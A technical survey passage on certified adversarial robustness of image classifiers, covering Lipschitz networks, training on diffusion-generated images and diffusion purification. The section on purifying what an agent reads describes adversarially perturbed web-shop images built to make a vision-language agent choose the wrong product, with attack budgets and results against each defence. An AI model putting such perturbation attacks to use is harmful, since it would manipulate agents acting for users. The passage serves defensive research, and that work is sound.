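The architectural constraints do not explain why these networks fail to generalise. Prach and Lampert trained one 1-Lipschitz design with two settings of the same loss. One setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy and no certified accuracy, and the other gave 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy.

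### Training on generated images

Since real CIFAR-10 photographs are limited to 50,000, researchers now add images from a diffusion model. Hu and colleagues trained the generator on the same training set as the classifier and asked it for images of each class. They scored the results with a classifier pretrained on 940 million outside photographs and discarded the 20% that least resembled their intended class. Certified accuracy at 36/255, in per cent, depended strongly on the mixture:

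| Images in each training batch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| Generated only | 75.4 | 47.6 |
| One real to one generated | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| One real to three generated | 78.1 | 50.1 |

The outside photographs account for little of the improvement. Filtering added 0.3 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and slightly over one point on CIFAR-100. Most of the improvement came from a generator trained only on the original training set, so new information about the world can't explain it.

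Hu and colleagues think generated images help because they are easier to classify on average. A Lipschitz network uses much of its limited capacity on outliers and on photographs near the decision boundary. Adding easier images reduces the share of these hard cases, which leaves more capacity for a robust boundary for the rest. The nearest-neighbour argument suggests that generated images also help by filling gaps between the photographs, which would matter most for networks large enough to overfit.

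LipNeXt's results fit this second reason. Hu and colleagues used the generated images from the earlier study to raise the certified accuracy of their 256-million-parameter network from 73.2% to 79.2% at 36/255. The gain increased with the radius, to 9.2 points at 72/255 and 11.6 at 108/255. With the extra images, doubling the number of parameters helped again and brought certified accuracy at 36/255 to 81.7%.

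Generated images still help less than real ones. According to Prach and Lampert, the 2023 study added a million images, making the training set about 21 times as large. At five points per doubling, that should have added about 22 points, but the gain was 8.9. The flattening at the top of the S-curve probably explains some of the shortfall. In their own tests with a million generated images, Prach and Lampert found that certified accuracy kept rising, but the gains faded when the network stayed the same size. The estimated accuracy of randomised smoothing without a denoiser grew more steadily. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) examines the same use of generated data and how best to scale certified training with it.

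The best Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 therefore train on images from a diffusion model, the same kind of model that DiffPure runs on every input. Because these networks use the diffusion model only for training, a bad generated image may lower accuracy but cannot invalidate a certificate, and an attacker has no generator to attack after training. On ImageNet, Lipschitz networks depend less on generated images. LipNeXt reached 41.2% at 36/255 with real photographs alone, while generated images raised the earlier BRONet from 37.6% to 40.7%.

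Adversarial training also needs a great deal of data and computation. Bartoldson and co-workers (2024) studied how robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations grows with scale and, according to Prach and Lampert, concluded that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with the techniques of the time would take much more computation than training a recent large language model.

### When a denoiser replaces what it should restore

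The best denoiser outputs a weighted average of possible clean images, with no weight on kinds of image absent from its training data. The two-cluster example can be extended with a third class at 0. With noise of σ = 0.25, a denoiser trained only on the clusters at −1 and 1 moves 71% of the noisy copies of an input at 0 to within 0.1 of one of those clusters. A denoiser trained on all three classes would return 85% of them to within 0.1 of 0.

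The denoiser can also remove unfamiliar detail within a familiar class. In directions where the training images vary little, it removes most of any change, whether that change is an attack or a real feature missing from the training images, such as a rare marking on an animal.

Common corruptions, such as fog, blur and poor lighting, are not designed to fool the model, and many are unlike Gaussian noise. Natural photographs vary widely in overall brightness, and a denoiser preserves this kind of variation, so it should remove grain much better than it corrects haze or a dark exposure.

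Lipschitz certificates don't cover such changes either. Brightening every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by a tenth of the full range changes the image by about 5.5 in ℓ2 norm, eleven times the radius of 0.495 in the earlier example. A smooth classifier might still give the right answer, but only a test can show whether it does. None of the experiments described so far tests a Lipschitz network and a purifier on the same common corruptions, so we can't tell from them which handles corruptions better.

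### Purifying what an agent reads

Diffusion purifiers usually work at the fixed resolution of their diffusion model. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a different kind of input, the screenshots and photographs that an agent reads and acts on. The agent was built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images. It had two tasks. In one, it answered questions about text in photographs from the TextVQA collection. In the other, it picked a requested product from five on a 960 by 540 pixel web-shop page, where the attacker had altered the photo of one wrong product.

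All the purifiers used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. The main one, Divide-and-Conquer, adds more noise inside a region that the agent's model attends to and less elsewhere. Shrinking the whole input to 256 by 256, as the official version does, reduced clean accuracy on TextVQA by 35.7 percentage points. Cutting the input into overlapping tiles at its original resolution and purifying each one reduced it by 4.0 points. Much of the larger loss may come from the shrinking, which can make small text unreadable before denoising starts.

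The tiled version's 4.0-point loss of accuracy also depends on a vote over twenty purified copies. With a single copy, the average loss was 10.8 points. Voting can recover accuracy only if different copies lead to errors on different questions, so the purifier was evidently altering some text at random. On the web-shop pages, the purifier lowered accuracy by 3.0 points. The product photos there came from ImageNet, as did the diffusion model's training images, so the pages differed from the training images in layout and size but not in what the photos showed.

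The web-shop attacks changed pixel values by up to 64/255, eight times the usual budget, and people could still recognise the products. Lin and colleagues compared attackers who knew the agent's model but not the defence with attackers who also optimised through the defence on the page under test. DC-4 is Divide-and-Conquer with four denoising steps, and DC-4⁺ adds more noise outside the attended region. SSNI, or sample-specific noise injection, chooses its noise level from the input, and DiffCAP decides from image features when to stop adding noise. All figures are percentages or percentage points:

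| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Accuracy, defence unknown | Accuracy, defence known | Attacked pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 | 60 |
| DC-4⁺ | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 | 60 |
| Fixed noise level of 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 | 60 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 | 60 |
| Gaussian noise of 16 steps | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 | 60 |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 45.0 | 30.0 | 20 |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 | 20 |

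Against an attacker who doesn't know the defence, diffusion purification is much better than JPEG compression or added noise, with a similar loss of clean accuracy. The advantage held on 273 new pages, where DC-4 kept 83.2% and the best simple method kept 44.0%. It also held with a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The figures for an attacker who knows the defence are upper bounds on accuracy, as Lin and colleagues point out, and some are probably loose. When they extended the attack from 60 to 180 steps on 20 pages and added a restart, accuracy with the fixed noise level fell from 95% to 80%, while DC-4's fell by only 2.5 points. With 60 pages, a result near 50% also has a sampling uncertainty of about ±13 points. DC-4⁺'s 80.8% is promising, but it needs testing against a longer attack before anyone relies on it.

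Lin and colleagues also found that the robustness came from the amount of noise added everywhere. Removing DC-4's attended region lowered accuracy from 87.5% to 84.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. A fixed noise level of 0.175 gave 75.0% accuracy, whereas SSNI gave 56.7% with the same loss of clean accuracy. Accuracy rose to 88.3% at a noise level of 0.3 but fell to 81.7% at 0.4, which reduced clean accuracy by 15.5 points.

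SSNI failed because its estimate hardly responded to the attack. It raised the noise level by only about 1% on photos with smooth, slowly varying perturbations. These perturbations resemble the gentle shading in natural photographs, so a model of natural images barely registers them. A defender therefore can't rely on training data to estimate how strong an attack is.

### Separating the data from the defence

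Most published comparisons change the defence and its training data together. To separate their effects, researchers could take nested subsets of CIFAR-10, from about 6,000 images up to all 50,000, and train a diffusion model, two ordinary classifiers and two Lipschitz networks from scratch on each subset. One ordinary classifier and one Lipschitz network would train only on real images. The other two would also train on images generated by that subset's diffusion model, without any filtering by a model pretrained on other data.

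The researchers would then certify the Lipschitz networks and the denoised classifiers at the same ℓ2 radii and plot certified accuracy against the number of real images. If denoised smoothing had higher certified accuracy than the first Lipschitz network but not the second, its advantage would come from what the diffusion model had learned, and a defender could get the same benefit during training. If it outperformed both networks at every number of real images, its advantage would come from denoising and voting at test time.

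Another run could leave one class out of the diffusion model's training images but keep it in every classifier's. Any extra loss of accuracy on that class would measure how often the denoiser replaces content it wasn't trained on. The Lipschitz network trained only on real images would be the control, since it doesn't use the diffusion model. Testing the same networks on fog, blur and brightness changes would supply the missing comparison on common corruptions.
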